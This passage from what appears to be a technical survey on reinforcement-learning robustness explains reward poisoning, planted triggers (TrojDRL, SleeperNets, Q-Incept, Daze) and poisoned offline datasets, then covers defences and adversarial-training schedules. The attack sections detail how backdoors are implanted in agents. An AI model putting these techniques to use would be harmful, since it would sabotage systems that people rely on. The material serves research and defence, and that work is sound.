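Schott and colleagues exclude corrupted rewards because they assume that agents use rewards only in training, which is true of most agents. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) point out in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* that an ordinary fixed policy behaves the same whatever rewards arrive at test time.

But the agent learned that policy from the rewards, so if they were false, it misbehaves from its first day of use, even if nobody interferes with it then. Freezing the policy protects it from later tampering but also preserves the earlier damage. A survey of disturbances to finished policies can reasonably leave rewards out of its scope, but a designer deciding whether an agent is safe to deploy has to consider them.

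In-context learners are an exception to the premise. These networks adapt to a new task by reading a record of their recent actions and rewards, without changing their parameters. Sasnauskas and colleagues show that an attacker can mislead such an agent after deployment by falsifying the rewards in that record.

### How a small change reverses the best action

In the earlier delivery example, the robot's usual ten-minute route returns 90 and the eleven-minute route through the hospital ward returns 89. Suppose an attacker wants the robot to take the ward route and can change the delivery reward by at most $\Delta$. The attacker subtracts $\Delta$ after the usual route and adds $\Delta$ after the ward route.

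| Largest change Δ | Usual route, as the robot sees it | Ward route, as the robot sees it | Route it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 89 | Usual |
| 0.4 | 89.6 | 89.4 | Usual |
| 0.6 | 89.4 | 89.6 | Ward |

Any change above 0.5, half the gap between the routes, reverses the choice. If the attacker can alter the reward every minute, the changes add up over ten minutes on one route and eleven on the other, so about 0.05 per minute is enough. The robot's true return falls by only about 1%, which its owner may not notice.

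Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such thresholds exist more generally. No attack can force the target policy if the allowed change to the reward at each step is below one limit, but an attack can if it is above a second, higher limit. They also showed that, under mild conditions, an attacker who adapts to the agent's learning progress needs a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, whereas one who follows a fixed rule needs exponentially many.

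An attacker may also want to limit the total change to the rewards. Suppose the attacker leaves the ward route alone and subtracts 1.5 points whenever the robot takes the usual route, so that the usual route appears to return 88.5. The robot takes that route less often as it learns, so the attacker has to act less often too. If the robot takes it 100 times in 10,000 deliveries, the total change is 150 points.

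*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) calls a task attackable if the total change to the rewards can grow more slowly than the number of episodes. It shows that in linear decision processes, where rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features, a task is attackable if and only if some permitted reward function makes the target policy strictly best while leaving the rewards that policy receives unchanged.

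Some tasks fail the test, so they resist poisoning even when the learner has no defence. Suppose a robot chooses among speeds 1, 2 and 3, and its reward is a straight-line function of speed. A straight line is never highest in the middle alone, so no attacker can make the robot strictly prefer speed 2. The proof covers only linear models, but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also fitted such models to deep reinforcement learning tasks and found that the test separated the tasks that were easy to poison from those that were hard. They warn that the guarantee may not hold for the original task.

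Limits on the reward range also help the defender. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, when rewards are bounded, an attacker can't force some target policies by changing rewards alone, or others by changing actions alone. An attacker who can change both always succeeds, with total interference that grows roughly as the square root of the number of training steps.

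### Planted triggers

An agent with a planted trigger, also called a backdoor or Trojan, behaves normally until a pattern chosen by the attacker appears, and then takes the attacker's target action. Such an agent is more likely to pass its owner's tests than a poisoned agent that always misbehaves. The attacker therefore wants a high success rate when the trigger is present and an unchanged return when it is absent.

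*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) first demonstrated planted triggers in deep agents, using six Atari games. The trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in a corner of the screen. During training, the attacker occasionally inserted the patch, rewarded the target action and penalised the others. After the attacker altered 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%), the agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when they saw the patch.

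In Breakout, agents with a planted trigger patch lost a life an average of 20 to 26 states after the patch appeared, compared with 723 for an ordinary agent. Without the patch, they lasted as long as the ordinary agent. An attacker who could also override the agent's actions during training did only slightly better than one who changed only observations and rewards (24 states against 26).

TrojDRL's fixed bonus fails when the agent would lose more than the bonus by taking the target action. Suppose one action earns 1 point on every later step and the target action ends the episode with no reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first action is worth 99, so a bonus of 1 is too small to change the agent's choice. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) solved this by adjusting the reward to each situation. The attacker waits until an episode ends, estimates the future reward the agent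 could expect after each triggered state, and subtracts it from the reward in that state. The agent's return there then depends only on whether it takes the target action. A matching correction one step earlier keeps the rest of the task unchanged.

They proved that any optimal policy for the corrupted task takes the target action whenever the trigger appears and is also optimal for the original task. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker can set rewards of any size. In the example, the attacker needs a reward of about −99 to cancel the future gain, but the task's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a simple range check would expose it.

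*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) presents Q-Incept, which keeps rewards within their natural range by also falsifying the record of actions. The attacker finds moments when the agent did something valuable and rewrites the record to show the trigger and the target action. In the example, the target action now seems to earn 100 points (the 99 plus a bonus of 1), so it looks better than the action that earns 99.

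*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Daze, the most recent of these attacks, which doesn't alter the rewards. The attacker publishes a simulator that others use for training. If the agent sees the trigger and doesn't take the target action, the simulator carries out random actions for several steps. The agent does badly during those steps, so it learns to take the target action when it sees the trigger.

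| Attack | What the attacker controls | Conditions for the proof of success | Target action when the trigger appears | Clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Observations and rewards during play, sometimes actions | No proof | 99–100%, six games | Little changed |
| SleeperNets | Recorded observations and rewards | Unlimited rewards | 100%, six tasks | At least 96.5% of normal |
| Q-Incept | Recorded observations, actions and rewards | Rewards within the natural range | 62–100%, seven tasks | Little changed |
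| Daze | The simulator, without seeing the rewards | Acting at random is never optimal | 92–99.9%, nine tasks | At least 89% of normal |

The proofs concern optimal policies, which deep training only approximates. This helps explain why Q-Incept reached only 62% in a motorway-merging task. Rathbun and colleagues point to the task's design, in which rewards are never negative, so the attacker can't impose penalties, and a crash ends the episode immediately. SleeperNets reached 1.5% on the same task under the same limits on reward.

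For Atari, the Daze paper lists clean returns for Q-Incept that are identical to those the earlier paper reported at a lower poisoning rate, so they aren't evidence that Daze preserves performance better. In three of the simulated robot tasks, the trigger was an artificial flag added to the observation, which is easier to learn than a real object. Rathbun and colleagues also ran Daze's agents on two real robots, which crashed when the trigger appeared, but they give no success rate for these tests.

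Daze also shows how closely an attack can resemble adversarial training. Tessler and colleagues likewise replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones to test robustness, and designers deliberately vary simulators. A malicious developer could hide the attack among such features. Unlike them, the disturbance in Daze depends on whether the agent responded to the trigger as the attacker intended.

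A trigger can be a sequence of moves by the opponent rather than a visible mark, as in BackdooRL, a 2021 attack on two-player games. Attackers may not need to take part in training. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes InfrectroRL, which plants the triggered behaviour by editing the parameters of a trained network.

### Poisoned datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes without interacting with the environment, so an attacker only needs to add to the dataset or alter it. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) models such an attacker as seeking the smallest change to the reward function that makes a target policy best by a chosen margin.

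Attackers can plant triggers this way too. *CS-GBA* (2026) adds a trigger to the most influential records and relabels them with a high reward, for example the 75th percentile of the dataset's rewards. A range check wouldn't find the altered records, since many genuine ones have higher rewards. The paper tests the attack on three offline algorithms, showing the trigger either every few steps or in one continuous burst. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists an earlier dataset attack, Baffle, alongside newer attacks on robots that act on images and written instructions.

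### Defences and their evidence

Some defences are meant to remove the trigger from the agent's observations. A 2022 method by Bharti and colleagues learns which patterns normally occur in clean observations, then discards the part of each new observation that doesn't fit. When Rathbun and colleagues tested it against Q-Incept in the game Q\*bert, the attack's success rate fell to 18% and the return stayed high. They then ran the cleaning procedure themselves and trained the agent to respond to what was left of the trigger. After that, no setting of the defence both stopped the attack and preserved the return.

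*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies a similar method to agents that manage mobile networks and reports complete recovery with as few as eight clean states. It assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the patterns of normal operation, so its result doesn't cover an attacker who adapts the trigger to fall partly within them. These methods also need observations from a trusted environment, which someone with only Daze's simulator lacks. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, although inspection can miss things.

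A defender can also search for the trigger before deployment. Kiourti and colleagues tried a method from image classification that reconstructs triggers. It recovered the patch when the attacker had planted a single target action, but failed when the trigger caused random actions. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) searches for opponents' moves that set off a planted behaviour. Each search found them with a probability of at least 11.6% for one type of simulated robot and 36.6% for another, and flagged no clean agents. One failed search is therefore weak evidence that an agent is clean, but if repeated searches were independent, 20 of them would find the trigger in the first type of robot about 92% of the time.

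Other defences limit the influence of corrupted data without identifying it. Some learning algorithms are guaranteed to tolerate a bounded amount of corruption, but *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the experiments on one such algorithm for deep agents used only a weak attack that flips rewards.

For fixed datasets, robust aggregation gives a firmer guarantee. The designer splits the recorded episodes into, say, 50 groups, trains a policy on each and has the policies vote on every action. An altered episode can affect only the policy trained on its group. If 35 policies vote for a car to brake and 15 for it to accelerate, an attacker who has altered nine episodes can change at most nine votes, so braking still wins by at least 26 to 24. *COPA* (2022) was the first framework to certify policies against poisoning in this setting. It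 offers three ways of aggregating policies. For each, it certifies that the action in a given state will not change and provides a guaranteed lower bound on the total reward.

Such a certificate holds only up to a certain number of altered episodes. TrojDRL altered one state in 4,000 at regular intervals. In a large dataset of 1,000-step episodes, the same pattern would alter a quarter of the episodes and almost certainly affect all 50 groups, so the vote would provide no guarantee. This defence is better suited to attackers who can alter only a few episodes.

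### Why test-time robustness doesn't carry over

Training against test-time disturbances teaches an agent to keep collecting its reward when someone interferes, so if the reward is false, the agent learns to pursue the wrong goal reliably. For example, if poisoned rewards taught a delivery robot to cross a hospital ward it should avoid, training it with random pushes would teach it to keep crossing when pushed.

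Planted triggers also fall outside the usual limits on perturbation size. An agent trained to make the same decision for all observations that differ by at most 1/255 per pixel has not been trained to resist a patch that changes nine pixels by much more. If the trigger does fit within the limit, the two kinds of training conflict, because the false reward encourages a changed decision and robust training penalises it. Robust training might then weaken the trigger, to a degree that would depend on the strength of the penalty and the size of the false reward.

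No published experiment appears to test this directly, by training an agent against observation attacks on poisoned data and then showing it the trigger. The closest work is by Sasnauskas and colleagues, who trained in-context learners against adversaries that falsified their rewards. Under a learned attacker, these agents did significantly better than standard algorithms for simple choice problems, including some designed for corrupted rewards. But the agents had trained against the same kind of corruption they later faced, and their training relied on clean environments and known best actions, which a designer whose training data is already corrupt may not have.

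## Adversarial training: how agent and adversary are trained together

In adversarial training, the designer trusts the reward and controls the disturbances, but still has to decide when the agent and the adversary each learn and how strong the adversary may be. The timing of learning matters, for example, for a walking robot that chooses a stance before a push arrives from the left or the right, and loses points if the push unbalances it.

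| Stance | Push from the left | Push from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Lean left | 0 | −10 |
| Lean right | −10 | 0 |
| Stand square | −4 | −4 |

Standing square has the best worst case, but some training schedules never find it.

### A fixed adversary

In the simplest schedule that Schott and colleagues describe, the adversary stops learning before the agent's adversarial training begins:

1. The designer trains an agent in the ordinary way.
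2. The designer trains an adversary against that agent until it stops improving.
3. The designer freezes the adversary and continues training the agent against it.

A gradient attack needs no training, so step 2 is unnecessary. Its gradients have to come from a saved copy of the original agent, because otherwise the attack would change as the agent learns.

Training against a frozen adversary avoids the instability caused by an adversary that keeps changing. If the frozen adversary disturbs the dynamics, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* proves that the agent faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP) when the adversary disturbs observations instead, so memory can help. In the paper's small grid world, an adversary had repeatedly driven the agent into a trap, but a POMDP solver found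 a policy with eight memory states that almost cancelled the attack.

An agent trained against a fixed adversary can overfit to that adversary's attacks. A robot pushed only from the left learns to lean left, and then loses 10 points the first time it is pushed from the right. If the adversary was itself trained, it learned its attacks in the situations that the original agent reached. Once the agent behaves differently, the adversary may meet unfamiliar situations and produce disturbances that do little harm.

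### Alternating and simultaneous updates

In alternating training, both sides keep learning:

1. The agent plays against a frozen adversary and updates its policy $N_\pi$ times.
2. The adversary plays against the frozen agent and updates $N_\xi$ times.
3. The two steps repeat until neither side improves much.

In simultaneous training, each block is a single update, and the agent and the adversary often learn from the same episodes. This saves simulation time, but each side's opponent changes after every update, which can make training less stable.

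Updating the adversary keeps the agent from training against a single outdated attack, but it can cause cycling. The robot leans left, so the adversary pushes from the right. The robot then leans right, the adversary switches to the left, and the cycle repeats. With long training blocks, the robot may also forget how to handle the earlier push. Schott and colleagues warn that the agent can forget in this way if it trains too long against one adversary, and that training can become unstable if the adversary changes too fast. They write that designers typically give the adversary more updates than the agent.

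RARL, Pinto and colleagues' method in which an adversary pushes simulated robots, is prone to these problems because its two networks keep adapting to each other. The remedies either restrict what the adversary can do or train the agent against several adversaries.

### ATLA

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* alternates between training an agent and training an adversary that perturbs the agent's observations. The method is called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). Both the agent and the adversary use PPO, and each takes one update per round. The paper also tests agents with an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

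For each method, the researchers trained 21 agents, attacked each with hundreds of adversaries of six kinds, and reported the agent with median robustness. Each cell gives that agent's return without an attack, then its return under the most damaging attack. The penalty is the one Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 for changed decisions.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
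|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| Training on an older gradient attack | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 5,241 / 447 | 3,469 / −672 |
| Penalty, no adversary | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA, memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
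| ATLA, memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Training against a weak attack can be worse than no adversarial training. An older attack by Pattanaik and colleagues follows gradients of the agent's value estimate. On Hopper and Walker2d, agents trained against it did worse under attack than agents trained without an adversary.

Under attack, ATLA without memory or the penalty did worse than the penalty alone on all four tasks. The paper states that this version did better on Hopper and Walker2d, but its figures contradict this. Memory did not make ordinary PPO robust either. On Ant, an ordinary PPO agent with an LSTM still fell to −513. ATLA with both memory and the penalty was the most robust on every task. The paper's explanation is that the penalty makes the network less sensitive to small input changes, while the adversary exposes bad decisions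 that even a perfectly smooth network could make.

Sun and colleagues then replaced ATLA's adversary with their own attack, PA-AD, and compared the resulting method, PA-ATLA, with the strongest version of ATLA. In the table, "learned adversary" means the kind of adversary ATLA trains with.

| Task | ATLA agent under learned adversary | ATLA agent under PA-AD | PA-ATLA agent under learned adversary | PA-ATLA agent under PA-AD |
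|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | 3,663 | 1,224 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,058 | 2,576 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 220 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

On Ant, the ATLA agent appears robust until it is attacked with PA-AD, which removes nearly all of its return. Even against ATLA's own kind of adversary, the PA-ATLA agents score within 250 points of the ATLA agents, so training on the stronger attack reduced their return against the weaker one only slightly. On Hopper, however, the PA-ATLA agent scores 2,521 against PA-AD, the attack it trained on, but only 1,529 against ATLA's adversary, so testing with PA-AD alone would overstate its robustness by about 1,000 points.

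### Populations of adversaries

If the agent trains against old adversaries as well as the newest one, it can't forget the old ones without losing return. Neural fictitious self-play does this with one adversary and two networks. One network $\xi$ learns the most damaging response to the current agent, and the other, $\bar\xi$, learns to imitate the average of $\xi$'s past behaviour. The agent trains against the mixture

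$$\sigma = (1-\eta)\,\bar\xi + \eta\,\xi$$

where $\eta$ is the share given to the newest response. In the example, the average approaches an even mix of pushes from both sides. Either lean then loses 5 points on average and standing square loses 4, so the robot stands square. Schott and colleagues report that researchers combined this method with RARL for driving.

A designer can also keep many separate adversaries and draw one for each episode. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) takes this approach. The draw may be uniform or may favour some adversaries over others. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) calculate the probabilities instead:

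1. Start with one agent policy and one adversary.
2. Play every agent policy against every adversary and record the average returns in a table.
3. Solve the table as a game, which gives each side a probability for each of its policies.
4. Train a new agent policy against adversaries drawn with those probabilities, and add it to the set.
5. Train a new adversary against the existing agent policies in the same way, and add it.
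6. Repeat from step 2 until neither side's new policy does better than its current mixture.

Suppose the robot starts with leaning left and the adversary with pushing from the left. The adversary then adds pushing from the right, and the robot adds leaning right. In the solution to this two-by-two table, each side mixes its two options evenly, which is worth −5 to the robot. The robot's best new response to the adversary's mix is to stand square, which is worth −4. Neither side can then improve, so the procedure stops at the max-min choice.

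Training a population takes much more computation, because every round adds policies and every new policy has to play all the old opponents. In the worst case, PSRO has to add every possible policy before it stops. Even then, the agent has learned to resist only the kinds of disturbance that its adversaries could produce. Repeated alternation doesn't guarantee robustness either. Tseng and colleagues' Go program, which was trained this way, still lost most of its games to a new adversary when the program did little search.

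### Disturbances that change gradually, treated as a game

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, used PSRO to train agents on simulated robots. They call their method GRAD. Their adversary has the usual limit $\varepsilon$ on each disturbance $p_t$, and a second limit on how much the disturbance may change from one step to the next:

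$$\lVert p_t \rVert \le \varepsilon, \qquad \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert \le \bar\varepsilon$$

GRAD usually sets $\bar\varepsilon$, the limit on how much a perturbation may change per step, to $\varepsilon/5$, so the adversary needs ten steps to move a sensor error from one extreme to the other. Above $2\varepsilon$, this limit has no effect. It is similar to Zouitine and colleagues' limit on how fast friction may change, but GRAD applies it to observations and actions.

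Liang and colleagues trained ten agents per method, reported the median one, and trained new adversaries against each. Under gradually changing observation attacks, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than the strongest alternative's. On Humanoid, the most complex robot, GRAD's lead under action attacks was 17% with ordinary disturbances and 40% with gradually changing ones. When the adversary had to keep each disturbance close to the average of its last ten, GRAD beat the best alternative by between 5% (HalfCheetah) and 36% (Humanoid).

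Part of this lead may come from longer training, since GRAD agents trained for 10 to 20 million steps and the ATLA versions for 2 to 10 million. The proof that GRAD approaches an equilibrium covers only tasks with a fixed list of actions, whereas these robots choose continuous forces. GRAD coped less well with a changed robot. When Liang and colleagues limited the range of one of HalfCheetah's motors, GRAD's return fell from 6,047 to 1,369, although the two alternatives they tested did worse.

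Against WocaR, a defence that penalises a policy's estimated worst case, the adversary did the most damage with a tight limit of $\bar\varepsilon = 0.02$ and became less effective as the limit loosened. A perfect adversary would do at least as much damage under a looser limit, since it could still choose the gradual attack. The unrestricted adversary must therefore have missed more effective attacks that were available to it, and the tighter limit helped by narrowing its search.

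### Training on the worst episodes

EPOpt, a 2017 method by Rajeswaran and colleagues, doesn't need an adversary that learns:

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes in environments drawn from a fixed collection.
2. The designer ranks the episodes by return.
3. The agent learns only from the lowest-scoring share $\epsilon$ of them.

This keeps a good average from hiding a few environments in which the agent always fails, and it avoids the cycling that can arise when two networks learn against each other. However, it wastes most of the simulation. At $\epsilon$ = 10%, the agent discards 90 of every 100 episodes. The training also can't be harder than the environments in the collection.

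Ranking by return can't tell a hard environment from bad luck. In the earlier two-route example, the short route earned 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and the safe route always earned 6. The average over the worst share $\epsilon$ of short-route episodes, for $\epsilon$ of at least 0.1, is

$$\frac{0.1 \times (-20) + (\epsilon - 0.1) \times 10}{\epsilon} = 10 - \frac{3}{\epsilon}$$

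This exceeds 6 only if $\epsilon$ is above 0.75. Below that, the agent prefers the safe route, even though no adversary is present and the short route earns more on average.

### How strong the disturbances should be

The schedule determines which adversary the agent trains against. Whether the agent can learn anything from the disturbances depends on their strength, $\varepsilon$. Most designers choose this strength by grid search, training separate agents at several values and keeping the best. Testing five values with three runs each takes 15 full training runs, and the strength stays fixed within each run even as the agent improves.

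A penalty lets the adversary choose the strength itself. In SC-RARL, a 2018 variant of RARL for driving, the adversary pays for the size of its disturbance $a^\xi$:

$$r^\xi = -r - \lambda \lVert a^\xi \rVert$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily large disturbances are penalized, so the adversary uses them only where they do enough damage. Morimoto and Doya's earlier disturber worked on the same principle. Schott and colleagues print the formula without $\lambda$ and with a plus sign. The sign is probably an error, because it would reward large disturbances, contrary to their own description.

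A2P-SAC, from 2024, automatically adjusts a coefficient that gives the adversary more influence over the agent's actions when the agent does well and less when its performance drops. This removes the grid search for the adversary's strength, and Schott and colleagues report better transfer to changed dynamics in simulation. Training can also start with few attacks and add more later, with undisturbed episodes in between.

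PAIRED (Dennis et al., 2020) changes the adversary's aim. The adversary designs environments for two agents, the one in training and a second called the antagonist. The adversary's reward is the agent's regret, which is the antagonist's return minus the agent's.

| Environment | Antagonist's return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Narrow gap | 8 | 2 | 6 |
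| Sealed room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary trained to minimise the agent's return builds a sealed room, where the agent learns nothing. If it is trained to maximise regret instead, it builds a narrow gap that the antagonist has already got through. The method depends on the antagonist's skill, because if neither the agent nor the antagonist can get through the gap yet, the regret is zero and the adversary earns no reward for building it.

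### Reward-preserving attacks

A single attack strength, even one that adapts over time, can be too weak in one place and too strong in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from very large disturbances on open ground, but the same disturbances can make the bridge impossible to cross. If that happens and the bridge is the only way to the goal, no amount of training helps.

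The paper therefore limits the damage at each state and action. Let $Q^*_{\text{clean}}$ be the best achievable value without an adversary, $Q^*_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable value under the worst permitted attack, and $Q^*_\xi$ the best achievable value under attack $\xi$. The attack preserves a share $\alpha$ of the reward if

$$Q^*_\xi(s,a) \ \ge\ Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\big(Q^*_{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

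If the clean value is 10, the worst-case value is −10 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the attack must allow a policy that has fully adapted to it to achieve a value of at least 2. The current agent may still do much worse.

#### What the condition does to the agent's choices

The paper proves two properties for small problems with known dynamics. One is that if the uncertainty set is so large that the worst attack gives every action the same minimum value, the reward-preserving version keeps the original ranking of actions. In the earlier example, an adversary that could make a fall certain on both routes gave every policy a worst case of −20, so the agent had nothing to learn. With $\alpha$ = 0.6, the short route is worth 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 7 = −3.8 and the safe route 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 6 = −4.4. The agent can now learn, but it learns to take the short route, as it would without an adversary. It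 may become better at recovering from disturbances, but it has no reason to avoid danger.

With a smaller uncertainty set, the agent can come to prefer a safer action. It switches when

$$\text{worst-case gain} > \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \text{clean loss} + \delta$$

where $\delta$ corrects for attacks that leave more value than the condition requires. If the adversary can raise the fall probability to 0.2, the safe route is worth 2 points more in the worst case and 1 point less without an adversary. Here $\delta$ is zero, so the agent takes the safe route if $\alpha$ is below 2/3. At $\alpha$ = 0.6, the adversary may raise the fall probability only to 0.14, and at 0.7 only to 0.13. In a single decision like this one, choosing $\alpha$ therefore amounts to choosing a smaller uncertainty set. Over many steps, the method sets a different limit for each state and action.

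Averaging the clean and worst-case values directly doesn't work over many steps, because the averages generally don't satisfy the Bellman equation of any possible environment. The paper's algorithm first computes both sets of values, then adjusts a separate attack limit for each state and action, lowering it wherever the value falls below the threshold. The algorithm converges to a locally stable solution, which may not be the best one.

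A grid-world example compares three methods on a task where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and some cells end the episode with a reward of −1. Robust value iteration, which plans for the worst transitions in the full uncertainty set, produced a policy that stayed away from the goal. Ordinary planning and the reward-preserving version with $\alpha$ = 0.3 both produced policies that reached it.

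#### The version for deep agents

Nobody can compute the best adapted policy for a deep agent, so the method substitutes a copy of the agent that lags behind it:

1. Networks estimate the copy's return for each situation and attack strength.
2. The method tries 40 strengths, each three quarters of the one before, and finds the largest at which the estimated return stays above the threshold.
3. It draws the actual strength at random, with a 1% chance of exceeding that limit.
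4. An existing attack, such as a gradient step, supplies the direction of the disturbance.
5. The agent and the estimating networks learn from the result, and the copy moves slightly towards the agent.

The random draw in step 3 makes most attacks mild because it uses an exponential distribution whose average here is only about 22% of the limit. The estimating networks need attacks of varying strength to learn what happens at each level.

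The experiments took a SAC agent already trained on HalfCheetah for 20 million steps and trained it for another 30 million under observation attacks, with three runs per setting. Agents trained at one constant attack strength did well near that strength and worse elsewhere. Drawing the strength uniformly made agents robust across a wider range of strengths. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well. At 0.6, the agent beat both alternatives at every tested strength of the main attack and kept a higher clean return. Under two other attacks, agents trained at a constant strength sometimes did slightly better at particular strengths.

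These results come from one robot and three attacks. The main attack takes a single gradient step, and the other two are a random disturbance and another single-step attack. The experiments support the claim that varying the strength by situation helps training, but they don't establish the agent's worst case, because learned adversaries do far more damage on HalfCheetah. The paper leaves experiments on dynamics attacks to future work.

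### Noise and penalties that steady training

Two further remedies smooth the updates without changing the training schedule. Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020) add random noise to each of the adversary's gradient steps, a technique called Langevin dynamics. The adversary then varies its damaging disturbances instead of settling on one, so the agent is less likely to overfit to a single disturbance. Schott and colleagues credit the method with preventing a collapse into overly pessimistic policies. Too much noise would make the disturbances random, so the designer also has to tune the amount of noise.

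Yamabe and colleagues' time-discounted regularisation instead smooths the agent by penalising its sensitivity, most heavily early in an episode. If the weight at step $t$ is $0.99^t$, sensitivity at step 300 is penalised about 5% as much as at the start. The agent can still react freely late in the episode, but it gets little protection against an adversary that waits until then to attack.

### Does worst-case training make agents too cautious?

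*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) objects that agents trained for the worst case can do poorly when the attack is weak or absent, and includes ATLA and PA-AD in the work it criticises. Liang and colleagues similarly object that an adversary that can reverse the wind at every step is unrealistic, and that preparing for it may make the agent too conservative. The two-route and grid-world examples show that both objections are sound in principle.

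On simulated robots, the loss of reward without an attack has been smaller than the argument implies. The table compares ordinary PPO agents with PA-ATLA agents, using Sun and colleagues' results. The last column gives the share of episodes that must be under the strongest attack for the PA-ATLA agent to earn more reward on average than the PPO agent.

| Task | Clean return, ordinary / PA-ATLA | Under random noise | Under the strongest attack | Break-even share |
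|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 3,449 | 2,101 / 3,325 | 160 / 1,529 | 0% |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 4,178 | 3,007 / 4,129 | 804 / 2,248 | 17% |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / 6,289 | 5,486 / 6,215 | −660 / 3,840 | 16% |
| Ant | 5,687 / 5,469 | 5,261 / 5,496 | −2,580 / 2,986 | 4% |

The PA-ATLA agents lost at most 12% of the clean return. They also did better under random noise, so the training helped against a weak disturbance as well as the strongest one. An agent trained for random noise might do better still. On three of the four tasks, the ordinary agent is still the better choice for a designer who expects almost no interference.

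Liang and colleagues partly blame excessive caution for the failure of earlier robust agents under gradually changing attacks, but caution can't fully explain it. Every gradual attack is also a permitted ordinary attack, so an agent that guaranteed some return against all ordinary attacks would earn at least that much against gradual ones. WocaR agents did worse under gradual attacks than under the ordinary attacks used to test them, so those tests had missed the agents' worst case. Training for robustness can therefore lower an agent's clean return and still leave it vulnerable.

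*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* avoids a single compromise by training a finite set of non-dominated policies and choosing among them during use. A policy is dominated if an alternative does at least as well against every attacker and better against at least one. In the stance example, both leans and the square stance belong in the set, but a stance that always lost 6 points would not.

Suppose the real attacker always pushes from the left. A robot that tries each stance for ten episodes loses 0 points leaning left, 100 leaning right and 40 standing square. It then leans left and loses nothing more. A robot that always stands square loses 4 points per episode, so its total loss is larger after episode 35. But if the attacker waits for the first robot to settle on a stance and then switches sides, that robot loses 10 points per episode until it changes stance. The robot must also survive its trials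 and measure the points lost in each, so this defence can't be used where a single fall would destroy the machine.

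## Robustness by regularisation and by proof

Adversarial training lets a disturbance change what the agent does while it learns. Regularisation leaves the agent's experience undisturbed and adds a penalty to the training loss for decisions that a disturbance could make worse. Certification proves a limit on the harm that any disturbance of a given size can do. The methods below all address attacks on the agent's observations.

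Many regularisation penalties also include a worst case, and some find it with the same gradient steps as an attack. Regularisation differs from adversarial training in which action the simulator carries out. In adversarial training, the agent acts on the false observation and visits the states to which an attack leads. In regularisation, the agent acts on the true observation, and the false one appears only in the loss. A car trained by regularisation therefore learns not to swerve when its position reading is wrong, but it never practises recovering from a swerve.

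### Penalising a changed decision

Zhang and colleagues based their penalty on the bound described earlier, which limits the loss of return to a constant times the change in the agent's action probabilities. For PPO, they penalise the largest weighted shift in the average action that a permitted observation $x'$ can cause, and the MAD attack maximises this same shift. This helps explain why penalised agents can look almost immune to MAD and still lose a lot of return under other attacks.

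For DQN, the penalty compares the agent's usual action $a^*$ with its best rival:

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{x'}\max_{a \ne a^*} \big[Q(x',a) - Q(x',a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}$$

Suppose a car assigns a value of 5.0 to braking and 4.6 to accelerating, but the worst permitted observation changes these values to 4.7 and 4.9. The penalty is then 4.9 − 4.7 = 0.2. The penalty no longer affects training once the value of braking exceeds that of accelerating by at least the small margin $c$ for every permitted observation.

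A gradient search for the worst $x'$ can miss it, which makes the penalty too low. Convex relaxation instead computes a range that contains every output the network could produce, so the penalty can be too high but never too low. The simplest version passes a range through the network layer by layer, and the result can be very loose. For example, if two units always output the same number between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the computed range for the difference runs from −2 to 2.

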